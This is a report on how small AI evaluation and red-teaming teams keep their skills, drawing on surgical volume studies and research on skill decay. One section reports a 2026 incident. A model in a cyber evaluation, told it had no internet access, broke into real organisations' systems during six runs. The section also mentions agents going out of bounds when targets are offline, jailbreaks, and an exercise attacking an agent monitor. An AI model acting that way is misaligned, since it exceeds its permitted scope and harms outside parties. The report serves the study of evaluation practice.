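# Keeping evaluation and red-teaming skill in small teams that practise rarely

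## What AI evaluators and red-teamers do, and how often they do it

AI evaluation is structured testing of what an AI system can do or tends to do, scored by a stated method. Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make such a system fail or cause harm, in order to find its flaws before others do. People do both kinds of work at companies that build AI models, government institutes and independent organisations, often in small teams. A specialist in one field may take part in only a few rounds of testing a year. Surgeons, pilots and emergency doctors have long had to ask how much skill they keep between one case and the next, and AI testers face the same question in a much younger field.

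The term "red team" comes from Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. It was later used in Cold War simulations and computer security before AI developers adopted it, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The paper's working definition of red-teaming is structured testing to find flaws in AI systems, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's help, but it favours a wider definition that includes critically examining the whole project, not only the finished model. The distinction between red-teaming and evaluation is also unclear. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and found that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation". Elicitation, more narrowly, means getting a model to show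 its full ability during a test, which both evaluators and red-teamers have to do.

### One campaign, step by step

A campaign is one round of testing on one AI system, from planning to report. For example, a developer might give an outside institute access to an unreleased model, and the institute might test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

The testers start with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what they would be after, and where the AI system would make a difference. CSET points out that how much an attacker gains from a language model depends on the attacker's expertise, how they use the model, and the network they are attacking. Testers learn little about the network from testing the model alone, so the team has to decide early whether to build a mock one, and that takes someone who knows how real intrusions happen. If the team lacks some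 of that knowledge, it will overlook the same things in all its later work.

Test design turns the threat model into tasks with scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the usual forms:

- question sets and "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden string, and which software can mark;
- long written tasks, such as a laboratory protocol;
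- agent tasks in a simulated environment, where the model acts over many steps;
- attacks by human experts on the model's safeguards;
- studies of how much the model helps real people with a task.

The skill here is writing a task whose score tracks the thing people fear. In the institute's biology work, graders mark protocols out of ten, and a mark below five means that an essential component is missing. The institute then had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the marks were valid. It also gave its question papers to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Without that baseline, a model's score of 50% would be hard to interpret.

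The next task is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model does better with a good scaffold, the software around it that lets it use tools and break a task into parts. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, the UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. A team that elicits badly will report that the model is weaker than it is, and the score won't show the mistake. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do. Elicitation takes a hands-on feel for how current models behave, and much of this skill is tacit, meaning people can use it without having written it down.

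Red-teamers testing a model's safeguards look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round the model's refusals. The institute's experts have found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, but the effort needed for some kinds of malicious request differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

Running the tests takes engineering and operational security, and lapses in these came to light in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The instructions told the model, Claude, that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access, and in six runs it broke into the live systems of three real organisations. Anthropic now asks outside testers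 who work with its unreleased models under reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, have the model itself try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each challenge is solvable, write the limits into the prompt as instructions, and monitor each run as it happens (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Solvability matters because an agent whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish, and may go out of bounds.

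Then somebody has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. The think tank IFP describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question itself was flawed. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake on the way, which a check of the final booking would miss. Reading transcripts takes attention and a sense of what looks odd. The earliest runs in the Claude incidents dated from April, but neither company noticed anything until Anthropic went back through 141,006 runs in July. The incidents accounted for six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

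Judging severity means deciding what a finding shows and how much it matters. The same incidents make a good test case because the facts were fairly clear but Anthropic's interpretation of them changed. On 30 July Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's disposition to act as its makers intend. A month later, after also considering a further incident at the UK institute, Anthropic identified a security failure and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A clean result also needs judgement because, as CSET notes, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does.

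The last step is to write a report. The team has to tell developers what to fix and officials what to worry about, with the right degree of confidence and without giving attackers instructions. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that someone then track each issue, rank it by risk and check that the repair has not caused a new fault.

Evaluators and red-teamers have no settled manual. Participants in CSET's workshop acknowledged that red-teaming had no best practices. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announces a list that an international network of government testing bodies has since drawn up, but the list covers automated evaluations and includes open questions alongside the agreed practices. Beyond those agreed practices, a team depends heavily on what its members know.

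### How many campaigns there are, and who works on them

The UK AI Security Institute is the most open of the national bodies about its size, and reports over 100 technical staff. Japan's Cabinet Office, comparing institutes, put its total workforce at more than 200 in September 2025, including about 90 specialists. The institute began testing in November 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, or roughly 15 a year.

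Although the institute tests fifteen systems a year, hardly anyone works on every part of every campaign. Its testing covers cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), mentions separate test suites for cyber, for chemistry and biology, and for alignment. A virologist has little to add to a test of network intrusion, and someone who studies deception, such as whether a model hides its abilities, may have no part in cyber or biology tests. If, hypothetically, the biology group tested every system and shared the work among three rotating crews, each biologist would see five systems a year. Neither the institute nor the other bodies appear to publish how many campaigns each specialist works on. The number of systems is also only a rough guide to practice, since one model can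 go through several rounds of testing while another gets little more than an automated run.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The government has since renamed the centre, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its duties and main risk areas (cyber, biological and chemical) but gives no headcount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times CAISI's staff. If the British institute still had about 200 people, CAISI had fewer than 70, and only some of those would be testers. In November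 AP called the centre "tiny" and mentioned departures.

Other bodies are smaller, or harder to count. Japan's AI Safety Institute had 31 staff, including people who also hold posts elsewhere, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The achievements the Cabinet Office lists for it are mainly guides to evaluation and red-teaming and the leadership of joint international tests. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports that the Japanese government wants the institute to grow towards 200 staff. METR, an independent American non-profit, names its technical staff on its website but does not seem to publish a total. Between 20 October and 5 November 2026 it posted two reviews of sections of an Anthropic risk report and one red-teaming exercise. Reviewing a company's report exercises judgement but gives no practice in elicitation. In the red-teaming exercise, one person from METR and one from Redwood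 Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

Evaluators also practise some steps of their work more often than others. IFP expects most of CAISI's early technical work to go into building test suites. These can then run for years before they need major updates, while the staff who built them move on to other priorities. Under that plan, an engineer would practise test design intensively at first and then rarely, even if the centre went on to test many models.

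### Why the gaps are irregular

When testers work depends on when developers have a model ready. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites two CAISI evaluations of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, dated 30 September 2025 and 1 May 2026, seven months apart. About six weeks after the second, on 16 June, another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, which CAISI also had to assess. These intervals show how unevenly occasions for testing arrive, though they don't measure gaps in practice, because CAISI did other work in between.

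Dependence on developers for access is another cause. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can measure the models' capabilities. Independent evaluation firms also depend on developers' goodwill. Developers can limit these firms' access, as AP observes, or choose not to use them.

Testing can also stop entirely. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations, the same day its reviewers found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company's own tests resumed after a brief pause. External tests of unreleased models took "several weeks" to resume, according to wording quoted by Reuters, and Anthropic announced on 31 August that they were running again. It gave no restart date, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. An outside cyber specialist might have missed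 one campaign, or none if another developer had a model ready to test. The halt did not affect biology testers. The new checks may affect testing for longer than the halt did, because each campaign now needs more preparation.

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to halt its public assessments, but the centre kept evaluating models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its testers therefore continued to practise, although outsiders could no longer see their work.

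### An invented team, and six terms

Since nobody publishes caseloads per person, an invented team has to supply the numbers. It has five people and runs six campaigns a year. Each campaign lasts one month and occupies two of the five. If *n* is the number of people, *c* the campaigns in a year, *k* the people on each and *d* the length of a campaign in months, then the average number of campaigns per person, *v*, and the average gap between them in months, *g*, are

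*v* = *c* × *k* / *n* = 6 × 2 / 5 = 2.4

*g* = 12 / *v* − *d* = 5 − 1 = 4

So each person works on 2.4 campaigns a year, with about four months between one and the next. They may well spend those months building tests or reading papers.

If five people share the year's twelve campaign places as evenly as possible, two of them do three campaigns each, with gaps averaging three months, and the other three do two each, with gaps averaging five months. Specialisation can make the gaps much longer. If the team's biologist works only on biology, and the year's two biology campaigns fall in March and April, the next may be ten months away.

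This report uses six terms to discuss skill in such a team. Practice volume is the number of real cases that a person or team handles in a given period, here 2.4 campaigns per person per year. Recency is the time since a person last did the task, so the biologist who finished in April has a recency of six months at the end of October. Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use. Obsolescence is the loss of a skill's value because the task has changed, even if the skill is intact. For example, the biologist may remember perfectly how to get the best out of a kind of model that developers no longer build. Judgement is deciding what a finding means and how serious it is, as distinct from carrying out the test. Proficiency is performance at a required standard, shown by a test rather than inferred from years in the job.

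No study appears to have measured skill decay in AI red-teamers directly. One reason may be that such a study would have to score the same tester before and after a gap, and the field has no accepted way to score how well someone has red-teamed a system. CSET writes that it would be valuable to be able to say that testers examined one system well compared with another. Existing measurements of skill decay come from surgery, emergency medicine, aviation and laboratory studies of training.

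## Practice volume and whether more cases make a better specialist

Researchers have used insurance records for decades to compare surgeons' caseloads with their patients' survival. Most studies find that patients of busier surgeons and hospitals are less likely to die. It is harder to tell whether the extra cases made the surgeons better, which anyone deciding how many campaigns to give an AI tester needs to know.

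### Four things that "experience" can mean

A hypothetical surgeon has replaced 800 heart valves in her career. Last year she replaced 10, which was 10% of her 100 operations, and the surgeons at her hospital together replaced 200. Any of these figures could be used to describe her "experience" with heart valves, and they give quite different impressions of her.

Years in the job are a poor measure of how many cases someone has handled recently. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* reports that, within the same hospital, older physicians' patients died more often than younger physicians' patients, except when the physician treated many patients. Perhaps a long career helps only people who still handle many cases. But other studies of doctors' careers have not all found this pattern, and older physicians also trained longest ago, so the cause could be outdated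 training as much as lack of practice. A US National Academies report on a workshop held in 2000 listed as an open question whether someone who has reached a high volume must keep it up or can stay good on fewer cases.

### What the surgical records show

Luft, Bunker and Enthoven (1979), in *Should operations be regionalized?*, compared death rates for 12 kinds of operation across 1,498 American hospitals. For four kinds, including open-heart surgery and coronary bypass, hospitals that did 200 or more a year had death rates 25% to 41% lower than hospitals that did fewer, after adjustment for patient mix. For hip replacement, hospitals that did 50 to 100 a year had death rates almost as low as those that did 200. They found no relation between volume and deaths for gallbladder removal.

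Those were hospitals' volumes, from which we can infer little about any one surgeon. *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States* (Birkmeyer, Stukel and colleagues, 2003) separated the surgeon's volume from the hospital's. It used claims from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, to study all 474,108 patients who had one of eight heart, blood-vessel or cancer operations in 1998 and 1999. For all eight operations, patients of low-volume surgeons were more likely to die. The odds ratio, which is the odds of death with a low-volume surgeon divided by the odds with a high-volume one, ranged from 1.24 for lung resection to 3.61 for pancreatic resection. If 5% of a high-volume surgeon's patients died, an odds ratio of 1.24 would mean that about 6% of a low-volume surgeon's patients died, and 3.61 would mean about 16%.

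Birkmeyer and colleagues then worked out how much of the apparent benefit of a busy hospital came from its surgeons being busy. Surgeon volume accounted for all of the benefit in aortic valve replacement and roughly half (46% to 57%) in aneurysm repair, pancreatic resection, coronary bypass and removal of the oesophagus. It accounted for 39% in bladder removal and only 24% in lung resection, where most of the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps the hospital's nursing or intensive care.

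The share of a surgeon's work given to one operation also matters. *Surgeon specialization and operative mortality in United States* (Sahni, Dalton and colleagues, 2016) looked at the same eight operations in later Medicare data, covering 25,152 surgeons and 695,987 patients. It defined specialisation as the share of all a surgeon's operations that were the operation in question. In the paper's example, a surgeon who does 20 operations, all valve replacements, is more specialised than one who does 100, of which 40 are valve replacements, despite doing half as many valve replacements.

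The table gives their estimates of how much lower the death rate was in the top quarter of surgeons than in the bottom quarter. The specialisation and volume columns each hold the other factor constant. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and a negative figure means the top quarter had the higher death rate.

| Operation | Fewer deaths with specialisation | Fewer deaths with volume |
|---|---|---|
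| Clearing a neck artery | 28% (0 to 48) | 18% (−19 to 44) |
| Coronary bypass | 15% (4 to 25) | 35% (24 to 44) |
| Heart valve replacement | 46% (37 to 53) | 22% (7 to 34) |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm repair | 42% (29 to 53) | 74% (68 to 79) |
| Lung resection | 28% (5 to 46) | 4% (−32 to 30) |
| Bladder removal | 41% (8 to 63) | −16% (−72 to 23) |
| Pancreatic resection | 29% (−52 to 68) | 39% (−22 to 70) |
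| Removal of the oesophagus | 48% (−17 to 77) | −77% (−261 to 20) |

Sahni and colleagues count the effect of specialisation as significant for six operations, while volume has a clear effect of its own for only three. Specialisation accounted for 53% of the apparent effect of volume for valve replacement and 9% for coronary bypass. They give 100% for bladder removal, but that figure means little because volume had no statistically clear effect there. They suggest that specialised surgeons switch between tasks less and recall the procedure faster, but they did not test this. They avoid advising surgeons to specialise more, because nobody has shown that specialising is what improves the results. Medicare data also leave out younger patients, so the counts understate how many operations some surgeons perform.

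KC and Staats (2012), in *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, found a similar result in a much smaller group of 71 heart and chest surgeons, who did more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new technique arrived. A surgeon's performance improved more with experience of the same procedure than with experience of related ones.

### Does the practice cause the skill?

To get from these figures to the claim that practice improves skill, one has to argue as follows:

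1. Surgeons with more cases have better results.
2. They don't have more cases merely because their results were already better.
3. Their patients aren't easier to treat.
4. Their hospitals, colleagues and equipment don't explain the difference.
5. So the cases themselves made these surgeons more skilful, and more cases would do the same for others.

A patient choosing a surgeon only needs to know that higher volume goes with better outcomes. Harold Luft, who led the 1979 study, wrote that if he were hurt in an unfamiliar city he would ask the ambulance driver to avoid the low-volume hospital (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Does practice make perfect?*). A team lead choosing between two outside testers is in much the same position. But a lead who hopes to improve the existing staff by giving them more campaigns also needs evidence that practice causes the better outcomes.

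The correlation between higher volume and better results is well supported. For a National Academies workshop, the physicians Ethan Halm, Clara Lee and Mark Chassin reviewed 88 studies of eight procedures and conditions. A significant link with better results appeared in 79% of the studies of hospital volume and 77% of those of physician volume. None found that higher volume did harm, and all 16 of the studies with the soundest methods found a benefit. The reviewers warned that journals may have rejected studies that found no link.

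The most serious rival to the practice explanation is that good surgeons attract more cases. *The volume-outcome relationship* (Luft, Hunt and Maerki, 1987) compares this "selective-referral" hypothesis with "practice makes perfect". If family doctors send patients to the best surgeons, low mortality leads to high volume, and the two would be correlated even if no surgeon improved with practice.

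Early attempts to separate the effect of volume on results from the effect of results on volume mostly weakened the case for practice. The Incidental Economist quotes a literature review by David Barker, Gary Rosenthal and Peter Cram that covers most of them. Luft's own follow-up in 1980 found that results affected volume more than volume affected results. Hughes and colleagues found strong effects in both directions in 1988. Two studies in the late 1990s, by Hamilton and Ho and by Hamilton and Hamilton, in effect compared each hospital with itself over time, since a hospital that is simply good should be good in quiet years as well as busy ones. After allowing for fixed differences in quality between hospitals in this way, they found no evidence that practice helped. Farley and Ozminkowski found that the practice effect disappeared for coronary bypass but remained for some other procedures.

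A better test needs changes in surgeons' caseloads that are unrelated to their skill. In *Learning-by-doing in a highly skilled profession when stakes are high*, Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström (2014) used the opening and closing of entire cancer clinics at Swedish public hospitals. When a clinic closed, its patients went to nearby clinics, whose volumes jumped. Reputation had little to do with which clinics received them, because Swedish patients normally go to a designated hospital, usually the closest. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, the closures were largely a response to a 2000 law that barred regional health authorities from running deficits.

 

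The data cover more than 100,000 operations for breast, prostate and bowel cancer between 1998 and 2007. In the published version, *Estimating returns to hospital volume*, the same economists report that higher volume substantially improves survival. According to figures quoted by Healthcare Economist, doubling a clinic's yearly operations raised the chance that a patient was alive four years later by 2.9 percentage points on average. A 1% rise in volume went with a fall in the death rate of about 0.12% in the published version, compared with about 0.22% in the working paper.

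American researchers have also used distance this way, since patients tend to choose a hospital near home whatever the surgeon's quality. *Causality, Learning and Forgetting in Surgery* (Gowrisankaran, Ho and Town, 2006) studied three operations and, according to Avdic and colleagues, found that volume improved survival after heart surgery and aneurysm repair. *Market Size and the Returns to Surgeon Volume* (Domenella, 2025) found a significant effect of the individual surgeon's volume in hip and knee replacement. Designs that rely on hospital location are weaker in America than in Sweden, because private hospitals can open or close in response to local patients and competitors. Still, these results make it hard to attribute the whole correlation to referral.

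### Easier patients and better hospitals

Busy surgeons might also have healthier patients. Most studies adjust for age, sex and recorded illnesses, but billing records contain little information about frailty. A review by Halm and colleagues found that such adjustment made little difference to the size of the volume effect, though it could only account for what was recorded. Avdic and colleagues added medical histories and social circumstances to their model and concluded that changes in the patients did not explain their results.

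The bias can also make the practice effect look smaller than it is, if the hardest cases go to the busiest places. *Selective-referral and unobserved patient heterogeneity*, a study of hip fractures, found a stronger practice effect after adjusting for severity that the records miss.

The effect of a surgeon's volume is harder to separate from that of the hospital's. *Volume and Outcome in Cancer Surgery* (Halm, Lee and Chassin, 2000) describes a study of 1,972 pancreatic operations in New York State, in which 13% of low-volume surgeons' patients died, compared with 6% of high-volume surgeons' patients. Once the researchers included hospital volume in the same analysis, surgeon volume no longer had a significant effect. This is hard to reconcile with the 55% that Birkmeyer and colleagues attributed to the surgeon for the same operation. But New York had only four high-volume surgeons and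 two high-volume hospitals, and most of the high-volume surgeons worked only in high-volume hospitals, so the researchers could hardly separate the two effects.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, avoided this problem by studying heart surgeons who worked at more than one hospital. Their abstract, reproduced by Healthcare Economist (2009), reports that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with recent volume at that hospital, but not with volume elsewhere. If practice trained only the surgeon's hands and eyes, volume at any hospital should have improved results. Huckman and Pisano offer preliminary evidence that the benefit came from familiarity with a particular hospital's assets. KC and Staats likewise found that experience of the same procedure was more specific to one organisation than related experience was.

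In the Swedish data, the link between volume and survival was stronger at clinics with low staff turnover, which suggests that the learning stays with people rather than in the clinic's procedures. This can be consistent with the earlier finding if people learn partly about their own colleagues, equipment and routines. An AI tester might similarly learn partly about a team's own scaffolds, test environments and reporting habits, so campaigns at a former employer might count for less than the same number at the present one.

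Some of the advantage of busy hospitals doesn't require practice. In one study of heart attacks that the National Academies describe, about a third of the survival benefit came from using appropriate treatments, such as aspirin and beta-blockers. A quiet hospital could adopt those without seeing more patients.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the claim that practice improves skill. More cases do seem to improve results in some difficult operations, but the raw comparisons also include the effects of referral, and part of what people gain from practice is knowledge of their own workplace.

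### What a doubling of volume might be worth

Economists describe gains from practice with a learning curve, which they have applied to work as varied as shipbuilding and pizza making. A common form is

*E*(*n*) = *E*(1) × *n*^(−*b*)

where *E*(*n*) is the rate of bad outcomes at volume *n*, *E*(1) is the rate at a volume of one, and *b* sets how steeply the rate falls. In factory studies *n* usually counts everything made so far, which can only grow. Here it counts recent cases, so the rate of bad outcomes rises again if the caseload shrinks.

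Doubling the volume multiplies the rate by 2^(−*b*), whatever the starting point. Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab (2026), in *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, estimate from American military surgeons that doubling recent volume cuts readmissions to hospital by 17%. That gives

2^(−*b*) = 0.83, so *b* = −log₂(0.83) ≈ 0.27

Four times the volume is two doublings, and 0.83 × 0.83 is about 0.69, or 31% fewer bad outcomes. The published Swedish estimate corresponds to a *b* of about 0.12, which gives only 8% fewer deaths per doubling and 15% fewer for four times the volume. The first estimate covers readmissions and surgeons, while the Swedish one covers deaths within four years and whole clinics, so they don't provide a single figure to apply to another kind of work.

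Suppose, for illustration only, that the 17% applied to the invented team of five AI testers, and that each went from 2.4 campaigns a year to 4.8. If they had been overlooking 20 flaws in every 100, they would now overlook about 17. Nobody has estimated *b* for AI testers, and overlooking a flaw may not respond to practice as readmissions do. The team could double the number by taking on twelve campaigns a year instead of six, or by putting four people on each of the six instead of two, but with four people each might do only half as much of the work. If campaigns still last a month, each tester's average gap between them would shrink from four months to a month and a half, so a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of volume and recency.

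### Rare operations and individual surgeons

The benefit of volume is largest for rare, complicated operations. In one study of oesophagus removal, included in the review by Halm and colleagues, 17.3% of patients at low-volume hospitals died, compared with 3.4% at high-volume ones. That is one death avoided for about every seven patients who go to a high-volume hospital instead. For pancreatic resection, the reviewers put the number of patients per death avoided at 10 to 15 in most of the better studies, and for bowel resection, a much more common operation, at 50 to 100.

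Part of the reason is that dangerous operations leave more deaths to prevent. The learning curve may be another reason. In the data of Sahni and colleagues, the least specialised quarter of pancreatic surgeons did 0.3 such operations a year on Medicare patients and the most specialised quarter did 15.1, a difference of more than five doublings. For coronary bypass the figures were 19.9 and 47.2, little more than one doubling. Even if each doubling of volume brought the same proportional gain in both operations, comparing "low" with "high" would show a much bigger difference for pancreatic surgery.

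Complexity seems to matter as well. Avdic and colleagues found larger effects for prostate and bowel cancer than for breast cancer, where the surgery is simpler. They suggest that a surgeon with many cases copes better with complications and differences between patients. The National Academies say that the gap between low- and high-volume hospitals tends to narrow as a procedure becomes established, so volume may matter most while a technique is new.

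Removal of the oesophagus is the operation for which surgeons' caseloads are closest to those of AI testers. Three quarters of the surgeons in Sahni and colleagues' data averaged fewer than two of these operations a year on Medicare patients, and the most specialised quarter averaged six. But with only 3,314 patients, the confidence intervals are wide enough to include anything from a large benefit of specialisation to some harm. Even a national insurance database therefore provides little evidence of how much one or two extra cases help at caseloads this small.

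Volume is an even weaker guide to any one person's results. The National Academies note that some low-volume providers have excellent results and some high-volume ones have very poor results. Norman Hertzer, a vascular surgeon at the workshop, said the low-volume group includes newly trained surgeons who may have the latest skills and veterans with good records who are cutting down before retirement. A surgeon can also be busy at one hospital and do only a few cases at another. The cut-offs are sometimes close together. Some studies of neck-artery surgery compared surgeons who did fewer than three operations with those who did more than twelve, and surgeons in between often looked no different from either group.

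Chance also makes results from a few cases hard to interpret. If each patient has a 10% risk of death, a surgeon who treats five patients a year has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of losing none of them, and would then look excellent. Shahian and Normand (2003) recommend supplementing or replacing volume standards with risk-adjusted results wherever possible. They accept referral based on volume mainly for operations such as pancreatic resection and removal of the oesophagus, where results differ most between low- and high-volume providers.

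## Skill decay when practice stops

Busier specialists also have shorter gaps between cases, so caseload records can't isolate the effect of a gap alone. That requires measuring the same people before and after they stop practising. Psychologists have done this since the early 1900s, mostly in laboratories and over days or weeks. More recently, economists have used hospital records to follow doctors through breaks in their work.

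### Measuring what people forget

In the usual experiment, researchers train people on a task until they reach a set level, and record how well they do. The trainees then go without the task for a known period, which psychologists call the retention interval, and take the test again. Researchers often express the change as

*d* = (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *SD*

where *M*₁ is the average score at the end of training, *M*₂ the average at the retest, and *SD* the standard deviation, a measure of how far people's scores spread around the average. If *d* is −0.5, someone who was exactly average among the freshly trained would now do better than only about 31% of them. Dividing by the spread allows researchers to pool results from tasks as different as typing and surgery.

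*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes the earliest experimenters, who trained themselves. The psychologist Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Another, Hill, tried typing again after 25 years without practice and once more after 50, when he was over 80. These experimenters typically could not match their old performance at first, but they regained it in less time than they had originally needed to reach it.

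Quick relearning helps people returning to a job, but it makes forgetting hard to measure because the retest is itself practice. Suppose a trainee scores 80 at the end of training and, months later, scores 60, 70 and 78 on three attempts. The true loss is 20 points, but a researcher who averages the three attempts will report a loss of about 11. Repeated tests over the months make this worse. Swift also trained two people to juggle over 42 days, tested them every month for five months, and tested them again at 18 months. The five monthly tests had given them extra practice, so their final score can't show how much skill they would have lost in 18 months without any.

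A cleaner design retests one group only after the shorter gap, another only after the longer gap, and a third after both. Comparing the second and third groups at the final test shows how much the extra test helped. Tatel notes that few researchers use this design.

A second difficulty is that people can trade speed for accuracy. Someone who feels rusty may avoid extra errors by working much more slowly, so counting errors alone would miss the loss of skill. An AI tester with a fixed deadline may not be able to slow down.

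### What the meta-analyses found

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), the best-known meta-analysis on this subject, pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. Skill loss ranged from almost nothing immediately after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. Performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), and accuracy declined more than speed (1.02 against 0.33). Much of an AI tester's work is cognitive, and accuracy matters in most of it.

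The detailed results don't clearly show the steady decline that the headline figures suggest. Tatel redid the analysis using only studies published by 1998 and only skills with a motor component, meaning the person has to perform a physical action, not just describe it. The table shows both sets of losses in standard deviations, with the number of data points in brackets. The motor-skill column covers accuracy only, and its first row includes gaps of less than a day.

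| Gap | All tasks, Arthur and colleagues | Motor skills, Tatel |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

The first column shows more loss after a week than after two months, which is not how people forget. This is probably because researchers used different tasks for different gaps, and tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which Tatel left out, are forgotten within days. The invented team's average gap of four months falls in the 91 to 180 day row, where the two columns differ widely and have only seven and two data points.

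Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only training that resembled real jobs and found a smaller average loss, 0.38 standard deviations across 111 effects. Losses after gaps of more than a day ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relation to the length of the gap, but a regression linked longer gaps to greater loss, so time still seems to matter. No gap in the data was longer than 180 days.

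Wang also found that skill may hold up better on complex tasks than on simple ones. Tatel reports that it fell by 0.50 standard deviations on tasks with few distinct steps and by 0.26 on tasks with many. Marshall Farr, who reviewed the field in 1987, had proposed that people remember a complex, well-organised task better because they have to process it more deeply to learn it at all. But the loss was greater on tasks where people had to coordinate their actions closely, in sequence and at speed, rising from 0.29 for the least demanding to 0.45 for the most demanding. Red-teaming an AI agent involves many steps and constantly changing conditions, which went with better retention in Wang's data, but it can also require close coordination.

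The largest review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), covers 1,344 effects from 457 reports. It treats time without practice as a continuous variable, whereas earlier reviews sorted it into uneven bins. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. Half the gain from training was lost after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed, and 11 months for measures that combined the two.

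These figures come from much better data than earlier ones, but the data still include few long gaps in practice. In Tatel's dissertation, which covers the same number of sources, 44% of the retention intervals were shorter than a week and only 29 out of 493 were longer than six months. Tatel found that curves fitted the data no better than straight lines.

### Four idle months

With the 2025 figures we can estimate what a gap costs the invented team. Its testers wait an average of four months between campaigns. For accuracy, the loss is

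4 × 0.08 = 0.32 standard deviations

If half the training gain is gone after 6.5 months, half the gain is 6.5 × 0.08 = 0.52 and the whole gain is 1.04. The share lost is therefore

0.32 / 1.04 ≈ 0.31

or just under a third. A tester who was average among freshly trained colleagues would now do better than about 37% of them.

The table shows the same calculation for the team's other gaps. The last column also assumes that half is gone after 6.5 months, but that people lose the same fraction of what remains each month instead of the same amount.

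| Gap | Loss in standard deviations | Share of gain lost, straight line | Share of gain lost, constant fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.24 | 23% | 27% |
| 4 months | 0.32 | 31% | 35% |
| 5 months | 0.40 | 38% | 41% |
| 10 months (the biologist) | 0.80 | 77% | 66% |

Which version is right hardly matters at four months, but it matters more at ten. The straight line leaves nothing of the training after 13 months, which is absurd, since people who relearned typing after years away had clearly kept some of their skill.

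The assumption about motor skills is more doubtful. The 2025 review covers skills that end in a physical action, such as inserting a breathing tube, whereas red-teaming depends on thinking of an attack or noticing something odd in a long transcript. The older meta-analyses suggest that these cognitive skills might fade faster. Wang found the greatest decay in tasks with moderate cognitive demands and hardly any physical ones.

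The figures in the review by Arthur and colleagues describe skills that people use little or not at all, but testers are rarely idle between campaigns. They build tests, read papers and discuss other people's findings. Mentally rehearsing a task slows forgetting, and it works better for cognitive tasks than for physical ones, according to a meta-analysis by Driskell, Copper and Moran that the review cites. Arthur and colleagues counted such rehearsal as practice and excluded studies that involved it. The higher losses they found for cognitive work therefore describe people who had stopped thinking about the task, or at least had not been told to rehearse it.

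The "gain" in the calculation is also only what trainees learned in an experiment, which may have lasted an afternoon. A tester with five years' experience has learned far more than that, and nobody has shown that a third of it disappears in four months. One working paper on human capital depreciation, listed by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, suggests that skill declines more slowly among experienced workers in a mostly non-physical job. It used the partly random assignment of teachers in Greece and found that each extra year a teacher had spent out of formal employment lowered pupils' test scores by 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers put the depreciation of skill at 4.3%, far less than a third. The 0.09 can't be compared directly with 0.08 a month, because pupils' scores depend on much besides the teacher.

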